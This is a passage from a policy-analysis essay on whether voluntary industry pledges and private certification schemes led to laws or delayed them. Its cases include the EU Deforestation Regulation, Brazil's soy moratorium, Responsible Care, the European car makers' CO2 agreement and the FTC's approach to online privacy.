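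The same paperwork would not be enough under the EUDR. According to the 2016 guidance, chain-of-custody certification traces a product to the previous company that held it, not to the forest, and a certified product may mix wood from several sources. An importer with a valid certificate could therefore still lack the coordinates the EUDR requires.

Treating certificates as proof would give forest managers and companies a strong incentive to look for the most lenient auditor, because they pay the auditors who certify them. *Implementing the EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026), by ECOS, an environmental group that works on technical standards, warns that voluntary schemes have limitations as support for compliance. The European Forest Institute (EFI, 2026) advises companies to check how credible a scheme is and which of the law's requirements it covers, and to record its limitations.

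Certifiers still have a large market to gain. The Commission plans to set up a repository of certification schemes to help companies comply, according to a summary of its 2026 review published by the Council of the EU. The FSC adapted in 2024 by introducing an optional add-on to its certificates that collects the information the EUDR requires. In *Transnational Governance as the Layering of Rules*, Bartley (2011) calls this kind of accumulation "layering", in which new rules are added to older ones and each affects how the others work. In *Dynamic Governance Interactions*, Gulbrandsen (2014) studies how certification programmes change after governments respond to them.

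### Why the laws passed

Private standards existed before all of these laws but did not necessarily cause them. Producers may have wanted protection from cheap illegal timber, private tracing systems may have made a legal duty practical, and companies' unmet promises may have persuaded lawmakers that voluntary action had failed. The documents support some of these explanations better than others.

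#### Protection from cheap timber

The Lacey Act amendments owed a lot to American timber companies. In 2004 a study by the consultants Seneca Creek Associates for the American Forest & Paper Association estimated that illegal wood lowered world timber prices by 7 to 16% and cost American producers about $460 million a year in lost exports. The association then joined environmental groups in supporting the amendments. Cashore and Stone call this an alliance of "Bootleggers and Baptists", a phrase the economist Bruce Yandle coined in 1983. His example was preachers and illegal distillers who both wanted the law to keep bars closed on Sundays.

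The evidence for this motive is strong, because the industry calculated its gain four years before the law passed. But American producers would have profited from the law even if the FSC had never existed, so the Lacey Act is weak evidence that private standards lead to public ones.

The association's later conduct also fits self-interest. It had supported a law that mainly burdened foreign competitors, but in 2024 it lobbied to delay the EUDR, which would have burdened American exporters by requiring the association's members to trace wood pulp to the plots where the trees grew.

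#### Tracing systems that already existed

The text of the Timber Regulation is direct evidence that lawmakers used private systems to make a legal duty cheaper to meet. According to its preamble, companies whose systems already comply should not have to set up new ones. It also allows companies to use certificates in their risk assessments, to recognise good practice.

This shows that certification influenced what the law contained, but is weaker evidence that the law would have failed without it. The EU could also draw on other systems, including FLEGT licences and the permits that governments issue for trade in endangered species. Private systems probably mattered most as evidence against the objection that nobody could trace timber through a long supply chain, since thousands of companies were already doing so.

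Private systems helped less with the EUDR. They had rarely required the coordinates of every plot, and the EU had to build a public database to receive companies' statements. The EU later cited problems with that database as one reason for postponing the law.

#### Promises that companies missed

In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, an association of large retailers and manufacturers, promised that its members would help achieve zero net deforestation by 2020. The pledge covered soy, palm oil, beef, and paper and pulp. By 2019 it was clear the members would miss the target.

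The EUDR's preamble refers to the New York Declaration on Forests instead of this promise. Dozens of governments and many large companies endorsed the declaration in 2014. It called on the private sector to end deforestation for the same kinds of products by 2020. The preamble calls this "a goal that was not achieved". The law took its cut-off date from the declaration and the UN's development goals, and it disqualifies products from land cleared after 2020.

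In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a binding law, noting that voluntary initiatives, certification and labels had failed to halt deforestation. In an earlier case, European car makers missed their own voluntary target before the EU imposed binding limits.

But missed promises were only one reason for the law. The preamble gives more space to the weaknesses of the EU's earlier timber rules, and the Amazon fires of 2019 had drawn a lot of public attention to deforestation. Almost 1.2 million people took part in the Commission's consultation. The missed targets probably mattered most by weakening the case for delaying a law, because companies could hardly ask for more time to keep a promise whose deadline had passed.

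### The delays to the Deforestation Regulation

The EUDR was due to apply from the end of 2024. Shortly before that date, the EU postponed it by a year, and a year later it postponed it by another year.

Companies disagreed about whether the EU should delay the law again. In autumn 2025 Nestlé, Ferrero and the commodity trader Olam Agri were among the companies that urged it not to. A company that has already paid to trace its cocoa to individual farms loses money when its competitors get another year without that expense. But Mondelez, which makes Milka chocolate, asked for the delay even though it had run its own sustainable cocoa programme since 2012, so having a voluntary programme was evidently not enough to make a company want the law on time. European forest owners and timber industry groups also pressed for postponement or lighter rules, as did the governments of Brazil, Indonesia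 and the United States.

The European Union's *Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2025) gives the official reasons for the second delay. Officials expected far more traffic on the database than they had planned for, and trading partners and businesses had complained that the rules were too complex. A technical problem could justify a delay, but it does not explain all of the amendment's permanent changes:

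- Companies that make goods from products already covered by a statement no longer have to file their own or check that the original supplier exercised due diligence.
- Small producers in low-risk countries can file a single simplified declaration and can give a postal address instead of coordinates.
- The Commission no longer has to study separately whether to extend the law to other ecosystems, such as savannas and wetlands. A general review in 2030 will cover the question.

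The amendment also ordered another review of the law's burden, which could have led to a third round of changes. The Commission published the review in May 2026 and concluded that the basic text needed no further change (Chambers, *EUDR review lands but the text stays*, 2026). It estimated that the revisions had cut compliance costs by about 75% compared with the original law, according to its press release on PubAffairs Bruxelles. In July it also removed cattle hides and skins from the list of products (Baker McKenzie, *European Commission finalizes the EUDR product scope and information system*, 2026). Parliament and the member states could veto this change but not amend it.

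The EU deforestation regulation (EUDR) will apply to large and medium-sized companies from 30 December 2026 and to small ones from 30 June 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *EU Commission publishes simplification review of EUDR* (2026). As of early December 2026, a third postponement looks very unlikely. Condon's *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone* (2026) reports that a September workshop for Australian exporters removed any doubt about the start. But Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) warns that large palm oil companies risk violating the law.

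### Brazil's soy moratorium

The Amazon Soy Moratorium, a private commitment to protect forests in Brazil, led to laws against it. Traders made the pact in 2006, agreeing not to buy soy from newly cleared land, and later moved its cut-off date from 2006 to July 2008 to match a date in Brazil's forest law. The federal government endorsed the pact but did not make it binding.

The moratorium worked well for a voluntary pledge. *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs and colleagues, 2015) found that nearly 30% of soy expansion in the Amazon was on newly cleared forest in the two years before the agreement. By 2014 the figure was about 1%. This comparison may exaggerate the moratorium's effect, because farmers could plant soy on old pasture and clear forest for cattle instead, and because the government was also enforcing its own laws more strictly.

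Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020) dealt with these problems in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium Reduced Deforestation*. They counted all forest clearing, whatever the land was used for afterwards. They compared land suitable for soy with unsuitable land, in both the Amazon and the neighbouring savanna, before and after 2006. Stricter policing should have affected both kinds of land equally, so an extra fall in clearing on suitable Amazon land was probably due to the moratorium. They estimated that the moratorium saved about 18,000 square kilometres of forest in a decade, give or take 9,000.

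A more recent study in *Science*, which Sá Pessoa reports, found that the moratorium reduced deforestation in at-risk areas by 35% in its first decade without hurting productivity. It also estimated that ending the moratorium could lead to the clearing of up to 14,000 square kilometres over the next ten years.

#### How the states and the competition authority turned against it

Mato Grosso, the largest soy-producing state, sided with the farmers who objected to the moratorium. In 2024 it passed a law withdrawing tax benefits from companies that join agreements stricter than Brazil's environmental law.

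In August 2025 investigators at CADE, Brazil's competition authority, ordered the traders to suspend the moratorium during an inquiry into whether it was an illegal cartel. CADE's tribunal postponed the suspension until January 2026, and in November 2025 a Supreme Court judge froze all proceedings. The moratorium was effective because it covered about 90% of the soy from the Brazilian Amazon, which left farmers on newly cleared land with few other buyers. But industry-wide pledges like this are vulnerable to cartel inquiries because they are agreements among nearly all the buyers in a market not to deal with certain sellers.

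The tax law probably did more than CADE to end the moratorium. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the traders' association, whose members include Cargill and Bunge, announced its withdrawal a few days later. CADE's order was already suspended by then. Machado da Costa (2026), in *STF julga regra que tirou tradings com R$ 4,7 bilhões da Moratória*, links the traders' exit to R$4.7 billion.

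When the Supreme Court upheld the state laws in August, it closed every case about the pact, including the one at CADE, according to Folhapress' *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça* (2026). The ruling removed the immediate threat of a cartel finding but left the tax penalty, so traders still have a strong reason not to rejoin.

#### Why the pledge gained no support for a law

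Egg producers that had converted wanted a law because they had bought new barns and faced cheaper competitors. Soy farmers who complied with the moratorium had made no similar investment. They had left forest standing, and they would gain as soon as the restriction ended. The traders had spent money on monitoring, but much less than they stood to lose in tax benefits by keeping the pledge. So those who bore most of the pledge's cost wanted it to end, and they had more influence in the state legislatures than the environmental groups and foreign buyers who had asked for it.

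In Baron's model of the gridlock interval, activists can push companies further than any law would go, and legislators cannot penalise the companies for it. Brazil's states, however, found a way to penalise them. A pledge that goes well beyond what local legislators would accept may therefore be vulnerable even when it works.

The EUDR replaces only some of the moratorium's protection. The table shows how each rule applies to soy grown on Amazon land that a farmer cleared of forest.

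| When and how the farmer cleared the land | Brazilian law | Moratorium | EUDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, legally | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
| 2022, legally | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| 2022, illegally | Barred | Barred | Barred |

The EU's rule also applies only to soy that companies sell in Europe or export from it, whereas the moratorium covered everything the traders bought. China is the largest buyer of Brazilian soy and has no comparable law, so a trader can send China soy from newly cleared land and keep its compliant soy for Europe.

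## Cases in which voluntary programmes delayed or replaced a law

Brazilian states penalised companies for keeping the soy moratorium. More often, officials welcome a voluntary programme, and sometimes they then drop a rule they had been considering. It is often unclear whether the rule would have passed without the programme. The companies offering the programme were usually also lobbying against the rule, so the lobbying may be why officials dropped it.

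### Sweatshops and the Apparel Industry Partnership

The anti-sweatshop programme of the 1990s came closest to being a campaign victory. In August 1995, officials raided a garment workshop in El Monte, California, where workers were held in slavery. The next year, labour campaigners revealed that children in Honduras had sewn clothes sold under the name of Kathie Lee Gifford, a television presenter. Companies that had never employed garment workers directly now had to answer for conditions in their contractors' factories.

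Members of Congress had proposed two kinds of law, but neither passed. Senator Tom Harkin had been introducing bills since 1992 to ban imports made by children, and the Stop Sweatshops Act of 1996 would have made clothing companies liable when their American contractors broke wage and hours laws.

In August 1996 President Clinton brought together clothing brands, unions and human rights groups as the Apparel Industry Partnership. Eight months later they agreed on a code of conduct, which Clinton presented at the White House (Clinton 1997, *Remarks on the Apparel Industry Partnership*). Companies that joined would require their contractors to pay at least the legal minimum or prevailing wage, limit compulsory overtime to 12 hours a week and, in most countries, employ nobody under 15. Clinton was proud that the agreement was "industry-led and wholly voluntary". Branigin (1997) reported in *Clinton,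 Garment Makers Hail Accord on Sweatshops* that human rights groups outside the partnership were less impressed.

The evidence that a federal law was likely is weak. Republicans controlled Congress, and *Better Than Sweatshops* (1997), a Washington Post editorial welcoming the agreement, said they had left Clinton little choice in many areas but to act without legislation. The sweatshop bills would probably have failed even if no company had signed the agreement.

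The programme may have had more effect on the campaigners. In November 1998 some of the partners agreed to set up the Fair Labor Association to monitor factories. The International Labor Rights Fund (1998), one of the groups involved, endorsed the plan, but the unions and a church investors' group left. SourceWatch's *Fair Labor Association* repeats the critics' charge that two years of talks had kept the unions from mobilising while the public was still angry. The organising-cost model would predict this effect from a pledge. But other activists kept campaigning. Students founded a national anti-sweatshop group in 1998, and in 2000 they helped create a rival monitor, the Worker Rights Consortium, which gave companies no seats on its board.

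It is hard to tell how much the Fair Labor Association itself improved factories, but there is better evidence about the activist campaigns. The economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse found that Indonesian textile, clothing and footwear plants targeted by activists raised unskilled workers' wages substantially. Some of these plants closed, but the surviving ones hired enough people to make up for the lost jobs. The activists were pressing brands such as Nike before the association began its inspections, so the association did not cause most of these changes.

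Some laws did follow. Congress tightened the ban on importing goods made by forced or indentured child labour, and Clinton later announced that the government had doubled the customs service's budget for enforcing the ban, to $10 million. He announced a federal grant to the Fair Labor Association in the same statement, so the government was funding the voluntary programme as well as enforcing the law. California went further in 1999, when it made clothing companies guarantee the wages of their contractors' workers in the state, and it extended that liability to more brands in 2021. The Stop Sweatshops Act had proposed something close to this for the whole country. No federal law has set general standards for the foreign factories that the code covered.

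### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of the whole chemical industry suffered, and the share with a favourable view fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could lose its reputation because of a careless one.

The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, which members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association formally adopted in October 1989, a year after its launch. Every member had to accept six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures but not results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without setting an amount. Companies assessed their own progress, and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for falling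 short.

#### Members against non-members

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the reports of toxic chemical releases that American factories must file with the government, a requirement Congress imposed in 1986 in response to Bhopal. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996.

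Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox gave more weight to those for which a smaller spill triggers an emergency report. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a plant would normally emit each year, given its size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

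In a simplified example, plants of a certain type and size normally emit 100 weighted units and one plant emits 130, so its score is +30. If the next year's norm is 90 and the plant emits 115, its score falls to +25. The plant has cut its emissions by 15 units but has improved by only 5 compared with its peers.

Firms that joined Responsible Care were already dirtier than other firms of similar size in the same branch of the industry. They were also larger and better known. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members and no faster than they had before. The chemical industry as a whole cleaned up faster from 1990 than before, and cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but the acceleration came from firms outside the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributes the industry's progress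 mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

King and Lenox are cautious about the finding that membership slowed improvement. It disappeared when they adjusted for all lasting differences between firms, though that test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members might also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. And the programme may have done more to prevent accidents, which the emissions data do not cover. The safer conclusion is that membership did not speed up the reduction of toxic emissions.

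They suggest that a programme of this kind needs penalties and informed outsiders to apply them. Nuclear power companies had set up a similar body to reduce accidents, apparently with much more success. It could report a bad plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which on one occasion responded by ordering a plant to shut down.

#### The law that came anyway

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, did not stop Congress from legislating on chemical accidents. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required companies to inventory their hazardous chemicals, assess what a catastrophic release might look like and write a plan to prevent one. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, note that the programme had much in common with this requirement, and that the industry association was drafting the programme at about the same time as Congress was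 debating the amendments. The industry may have given Congress a model, or it may simply have anticipated the law.

The evidence that Responsible Care delayed the 2016 overhaul of the main chemicals law is weak. Senator Frank Lautenberg introduced the first of the bills that led to the overhaul only in 2005, so for most of the period from 1988 to 2016 there was little legislation for the programme to delay.

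The association also lobbied. Chemical makers had founded it in 1872 to protect themselves from harmful regulation, and this was still one of its main purposes. Its long defence of the old chemicals law explains the delay more directly than a programme about how companies managed their plants.

### German industry's climate declaration

Clear evidence of an exchange between a government and an industry comes from Germany. Companies there promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions, and the government put two measures on hold: a tax on energy or carbon, and an ordinance that would have made factories use their waste heat.

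Talks had begun in 1990 and then stalled. In December 1994, with Germany about to host a United Nations climate conference in Berlin, the government revived them by threatening to introduce both measures. In March 1995, weeks before the conference, 15 industry associations promised to cut emissions by "up to" 20% by 2005, compared with 1987. Most of these promises covered emissions per unit of output, so a growing industry could keep its promise and still increase its total emissions.

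The European Environment Agency's *Germany*, a case study of the declaration, reports that companies joined mainly to keep the ordinance and the tax from coming into force. The government warned that it would not hesitate to "use regulatory and fiscal instruments" if companies did little more than they would have done anyway. Critics immediately said that companies were doing just that. A revised declaration in 1996 dropped the words "up to", moved the base year to 1990 and added independent checks.

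Critics of German industry's climate declaration were largely right. Kübler (1998), in *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection*, found that by 1994 and 1995, before signing the revised declaration, industry had already achieved most of the cuts it promised for 2005. Part of the reason was German reunification, after which many inefficient eastern factories closed or modernised.

For cement, the numbers are good enough to work out what would have happened without a pledge. Böhringer and Frondel (2002), in *Assessing Voluntary Commitments*, fitted a straight line to the fuel that cement makers used from 1974 to 1995, in kilojoules per kilogram of cement:

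fuel = 43,636 − 20.376 × year

Cement makers promised to reach 2,800 by 2005. The equation gives about 2,780 for that year, so the industry would have slightly beaten its target by carrying on as before. The trend could have changed, and fuel efficiency gets harder to improve as the easy savings run out, so the promise may have required a little effort. This test is possible only for cement, because no other industry in the scheme had published enough data from before the declaration.

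Industry lobbied against the tax while it was making its promises. In November 1995 the Federation of German Industries and its Japanese counterpart argued in a joint statement (Keidanren 1995) that an energy tax would raise production costs out of all proportion to its ecological benefits. They recommended voluntary agreements instead. Some associations also made their targets conditional on other government policies. The electricity industry, for example, wanted the government not to retire nuclear plants early.

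A new coalition of Social Democrats and Greens introduced the tax in April 1999, four years after the declaration, in an "ecological tax reform". Some associations had feared that they would end up with both a pledge and a tax, and they did. But manufacturers paid a much lower rate than households. Kohlhaas (2011) describes how the lobbying power of energy-intensive industries helped push the government towards "second-best" solutions. Although the pledge no longer protected industry from a tax, it became a reason to tax industry lightly. In 2000, industry extended its promises, and in return the government agreed to postpone regulation and to take industry's contribution into account in the tax, according to the International Energy Agency's *Agreement with Industry on CO2 Emissions Cuts*.

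There is strong evidence that the government traded the measures for the pledge, because both sides described the bargain. It is less certain that the government would otherwise have adopted them. Ministers had discussed an energy tax for years without passing one, and a European tax proposed in 1992 had stalled. The waste heat ordinance never came into force, though a 2023 energy efficiency law requires large energy users to avoid waste heat and reuse what they can.

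### The European car makers' agreement

The best evidence that a pledge delayed a law comes from the European car industry. In 1996 the EU's environment ministers set a goal of cutting the average CO2 emissions of new cars to 120 grams per kilometre by 2005, or 2010 at the latest, and asked the European Commission to negotiate with car makers. *Beyond Voluntary* (Milor, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations from the archives of the French car maker PSA, which include confidential papers of the industry's lobby, the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA).

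In 1997 ACEA, the European car makers' association, made its first offer, which was to cut average emissions from new cars to 155 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2005. That figure was based on an old laboratory test that gave lower readings, and was equivalent to 169 grams on the new test. The European Commission rejected the offer as no effort at all. Makers of small cars and makers of large cars could not agree on how to share a bigger cut. Ministers set a deadline of March 1998 for a deal, after which the Commission was to propose a binding directive.

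At a workshop in Strasbourg in February 1998, Commission officials showed the companies what a directive might contain, including financial penalties for cars that used too much fuel and bans on selling them. The companies also feared the European Parliament, which had called for 90 grams. Officials signalled that they would accept no target weaker than 140 grams. Three weeks later ACEA offered 140 grams by 2008, a cut of 25% from 1995. Japanese and Korean manufacturers later promised the same by 2009.

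In its written commitment, ACEA said it assumed the commitment was a "complete and sufficient substitute for all new regulatory measures" on CO2, as long as car makers honoured it.

Milor argues that the car lobby was less powerful than the outcome suggests. The Commission's industry department had wanted a voluntary deal from the start, and privately told car makers in 1996 that it was prepared to reconsider the 120-gram goal. A voluntary agreement kept the matter under its control, whereas a directive would have gone through Parliament and given the environment department more say. In the theoretical models, a regulator accepts a pledge because it takes fewer resources than a law, but here some officials seem to have preferred it because it kept other officials out. The companies probably look weaker in the archive than they were, since lobbyists writing to their employers have reason to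 dwell on the pressure they face. The Commission's files, which could be used to check this, are still closed.

ACEA's pledge also involved lobbying. At the industry department's invitation, ACEA argued that 120 grams was unfeasible, and it hired the consultants Arthur D. Little to estimate the damage. They warned that the target would threaten 700,000 jobs. ACEA presented their study along with its offer of 140 grams, and the 120-gram target became something to "examine" for 2012.

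#### How long the agreement delayed the law

None of the European, Japanese and Korean car makers' associations met the target of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre on time, according to DieselNet's *EU*. The European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010) puts the average for new cars in 2008 at 153.5 grams. Car makers had by then made roughly 70% of the promised cut.

By then the EU was already preparing a law. In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose binding limits, and the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) followed in April 2009. It set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and from 2012 manufacturers that exceeded their limits had to pay. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, says that the failure of the voluntary commitment inspired the law.

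The length of the delay depends on what one measures.

| Event | When it was due | When it happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission starts work on a binding law | March 1998, if talks had failed | February 2007 | 8 years 11 months |
| New cars average 140 grams | 2008, under the pledge | 2010 | 2 years |
| New cars average 120 grams | 2005, or 2010 at the latest, under the ministers' goal | 2015 | 5 to 10 years |

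The best estimate is that the law itself was delayed by nearly nine years. This assumes that a directive begun in 1998 would have passed and would have taken as long as the later regulation did. If the directive had only an even chance of passing, the expected delay was about four and a half years.

The evidence that a law was likely is stronger here than in any other case. There was a deadline, officials had drafted options, and the companies' private letters show that they took the threat seriously. But member states had twice rejected Commission proposals to tax cars by their emissions, and the environment department admitted it was struggling to draft a directive. Governments with large car industries might also have weakened it, so a law in 1998 might not have achieved 120 grams by 2005.

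Emissions fell faster once the law existed, by about 4 grams a year between 2010 and 2015, compared with about 2.5 grams a year between 1995 and 2008. The European Environment Agency recorded an average of 140.3 grams in 2010, and the European Commission reported 119.6 grams in 2015. Fuel prices, recession and new car taxes also played a part, and laboratory tests increasingly understated what cars emitted on the road. Still, QualEnergia's *New cars’ CO2 emissions well below Europe’s 2015 target* (2015) reports that the industry met the binding target of 130 grams in 2013, two years early, which is hard to reconcile with the warnings of 1998.

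The Commission could also move quickly when it chose to. In 2001 ACEA made a voluntary agreement on pedestrian safety, and two years later the EU turned it into a directive without waiting for it to fail.

### Online privacy

In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, asked Congress for a law on online privacy. It had previously favoured letting the industry regulate itself. The law would have required commercial websites to tell visitors what information they collected, give them a choice about how it was used, let them see their own data and keep it secure.

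The FTC had surveyed the web and found that only 20% of the busier commercial sites did all of these things. CBS News reported that the figure was 42% among the 100 most popular sites. The agency concluded that self-regulation alone had not protected consumers, and its commissioners approved the report, *Privacy Online* (2000), by three votes to two. The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and objected to abandoning self-regulation.

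Companies that place advertisements across many websites had a particular reason to worry, because they could follow a person from one site to another and build a profile of what that person read and bought. The FTC held a workshop on the practice in November 1999. In July 2000 the largest of these companies, under the name Network Advertising Initiative, agreed on a code that let people opt out of the tracking. The FTC praised the code but still asked for a law, partly because the code would not bind companies that didn't join.

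The industry's pledge did not satisfy the FTC, but in 2001 President Bush appointed a new chairman, Timothy Muris, and the agency's majority passed from Democrats to Republicans. That October, Muris announced that the FTC would spend 50% more on protecting privacy but would enforce existing laws rather than seek new ones. *A New Approach To Privacy* (CBS News, 2001) described this as a reversal of Clinton-era policy.

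Muris (2001), in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, accepted that there were good arguments for a law but thought it "too soon to conclude that we can fashion workable legislation". The FTC chairman's main worry was that a law might be costly and badly designed. Congress had recently required banks to send customers privacy notices, and Chief Marketer's *FTC Chairman Calls for Moderate Privacy Agenda* (2001) quotes him on the result: "Acres of trees died to produce a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices." This objection to costly, badly designed laws would apply even if the advertisers had never written a code.

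Companies had also been making this argument. That spring, in a study paid for by a technology trade association, the economist Robert Hahn had estimated that complying with online privacy laws could cost $9 billion to $36 billion. The election probably influenced the change of course most, followed by industry's arguments about cost and then its code.

Critics quoted in Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked* said the FTC's refusal to recommend a law would penalise companies that already had good privacy practices. These companies were in the same position as the egg producers who had paid for cage-free barns, but privacy practices cost less to abandon than barns, and few of the companies lobbied hard for a law.

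The chance of a federal online privacy law was moderate at best. CNNMoney's *Senate eyes Net privacy* (2000) reports that Senator Ernest Hollings was pressing for one that year, but observers doubted that Congress was serious. In 2002 a bill by Hollings passed the Senate Commerce Committee, but the full Senate never voted on it. The advertisers' code lost most of its members within a few years, which suggests that the members no longer felt threatened by legislation.

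Some states eventually passed privacy laws of their own. California required commercial websites to post privacy policies from 2004, and in 2018 it passed the first broad state law giving people rights over the data that companies hold about them. Many other states have followed. By 2025, Congress had still not passed a general privacy law, 25 years after the FTC asked for one.

### Food advertising to children

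In 2005 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, concluded that advertising influenced what young children ate. It recommended that Congress act if companies did not voluntarily shift their television advertising to healthier food. The next year ten large companies, including McDonald's, Coca-Cola and Kraft, launched the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative. Most promised that at least half of their advertising to children under 12 would promote healthier products or habits, though each company decided what counted as healthier.

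Congress was never close to passing a law restricting food advertising to children. The FTC had proposed restricting television advertising to children in the late 1970s, and Congress responded in 1980 by taking away much of its power to do so. When Congress returned to the subject in 2009, it asked only for recommendations. In April 2011, four federal agencies published draft voluntary nutrition guidelines for food advertised to anyone aged 2 to 17.

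Food companies, broadcasters and advertisers nevertheless lobbied hard against the guidelines, arguing that a government standard would not stay voluntary for long. In July 2011 the industry initiative announced its own uniform nutrition criteria, which were weaker than the government's. The FTC's chairman welcomed them as progress. By October officials were telling Congress they would drop most of the restrictions on advertising to teenagers. In December Congress used a spending bill to bar the agencies from completing the guidelines without first analysing their costs and benefits, and the agencies gave up.

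In this case, lobbying is much more likely than the industry's pledge to have stopped the government's plan, because Congress wrote the obstacle into a statute. The new criteria may have made it easier for legislators to vote for that obstacle, since they could point to something the industry was doing instead. But the government's plan was also voluntary, so the pledge could at most have replaced a stricter recommendation.

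The pledge did little to improve the food advertised to children. Dale Kunkel and colleagues compared television advertising in 2007 and 2013 and found no significant improvement in overall nutritional quality. In 2013, about four in five foods advertised to children were still in the least healthy category. Companies had mostly kept their promises, but a slightly less sugary cereal could meet a company's standard without being healthy. The uniform criteria, which took full effect at the end of 2013, were somewhat stricter. No federal law has followed in the United States. Quebec has banned advertising to children since 1980, and Britain has restricted advertisements for unhealthy food around children's programmes since 2007.

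### The defence of voluntary programmes

A programme that one company or a small group writes for itself can be quick, but an agreement among a whole industry and its critics can take about as long as a law because it involves much of the same bargaining. Supporters of voluntary programmes argue that they are quicker than laws, and German officials gave this as a reason for accepting the climate declaration. Industry and government first discussed that declaration in 1990, and industry published it in 1995. The car agreement took about 25 months, from the ministers' request in June 1996 to the final text in July 1998. The binding regulation that replaced it took 26 months, from the Commission's announcement to adoption. The apparel partners took 27 months to agree on the Fair Labor Association.

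A law usually takes effect some time after it passes, because companies get a period to adapt. The car regulation imposed no payments until 2012. A pledge can in principle start at once, though the car makers' deadline was ten years away.

The argument about cost is more persuasive in theory. If a law tells every factory to install the same equipment, some will pay far more than others for the same cut in pollution. A voluntary target lets each company use its cheapest method. Böhringer and Frondel accept this reasoning but knew of no study that had measured the savings. They add that targets strict enough to matter take long negotiations, which use up some of the money saved. They also point out that a law can be flexible. Under emissions trading, for example, companies that can cut pollution cheaply sell permits to those that can't. The car regulation let manufacturers average emissions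 across all the cars they sold and join with others to meet a shared target.

Voluntary programmes can reach across borders more easily than laws can. An American law can't easily set working hours in an Indonesian factory, but a brand can write them into its contracts. A trade law might achieve some of this by banning imports from factories with bad conditions, but a blunt ban can harm the people it is meant to protect. Garment factories in Bangladesh dismissed tens of thousands of children in 1993 because their owners feared that Harkin's bill would pass, and some of the children moved into more dangerous work. In 1995 the country's garment exporters signed an agreement with two United Nations agencies to move the remaining child workers into schools.

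The car agreement also extended to Japanese and Korean manufacturers, but their commitments depended on the threat of European law. When they hesitated, the Commission told them that they could volunteer or face a directive, and they needed the European market too much to refuse.

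## What separates pledges that led to laws from pledges that replaced them

Statistical studies of hundreds of companies find that legal pressure pushes firms into voluntary programmes, as it did the Japanese and Korean car makers. One of these studies also measured what the firms got in return.

### Studies of many firms

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It eventually invited 10,167 firms to join this programme, called 33/50, and 1,294 accepted. The targets were not binding, and the EPA said members would get no relief from normal enforcement.

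Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found that enforcement increased for both members and other firms after the programme began, but less for members. They tracked Clean Air Act inspections and enforcement actions, from warning notices to criminal charges, at 1,257 plants owned by 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995. The chance that a member's plant would face an enforcement action in a given year rose from 5.2% to 7.5%, while for other firms' plants it rose from 6.1% to 10.6%.

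By 1995, membership had cut inspections by an estimated 26 to 37% and the likelihood of an enforcement action by an estimated 44%, after adjusting for differences such as firm size, earlier pollution and past violations. Firms that had recently faced enforcement were 12 percentage points more likely to join, which makes sense if they expected lighter treatment.

A pledge can therefore replace some public regulation even if no bill fails. The law stays in force, but inspectors visit less often. This may be a sensible use of inspectors' time if members pollute less. Innes and Sam estimated that membership cut releases by more than 45% of their earlier level, mostly in the first year. But Vidovic and Khanna had earlier found that the programme's effect disappeared once they allowed for trends over time.

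Reid and Toffel (2009) report in *Responding to public and private politics* that activists and lawmakers can each prompt voluntary action. Companies were more likely to disclose their climate change strategies if shareholders had filed climate resolutions against them or against others in their industry. Threats of state regulation also made disclosure more likely, as did regulations aimed at other industries. A pledge may therefore be a response to a campaign against a competitor or a bill aimed at another industry, so its cause is easy to misjudge.

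Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied Climate Challenge, a programme that the American electricity industry designed to forestall a law and that ran from 1995 to 2000. Utilities promised the Department of Energy that they would limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The department told them that "an effective voluntary effort may negate the need for legislation or regulation", and it set no penalty for breaking a promise.

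The study covered 132 large utilities. Of these, 62 signed at the opening ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 stayed out. Early joiners tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental bills, and they had spent more on pollution controls before the programme began. Late joiners had spent less than the utilities that never joined.

Early joiners cut their carbon dioxide per unit of electricity significantly more than outsiders did, but late joiners and members as a whole did not. The study reports a cut of 14.1% for early joiners and 1.6% for all members, but these figures are hard to trust. In the paper's worked example, a typical utility that joins early goes from 0.69 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour to 0.204, a fall of 70%. The 14.1% figure appears to be that fall divided by five years. Few utilities could have cut emissions by 70% in that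 time, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

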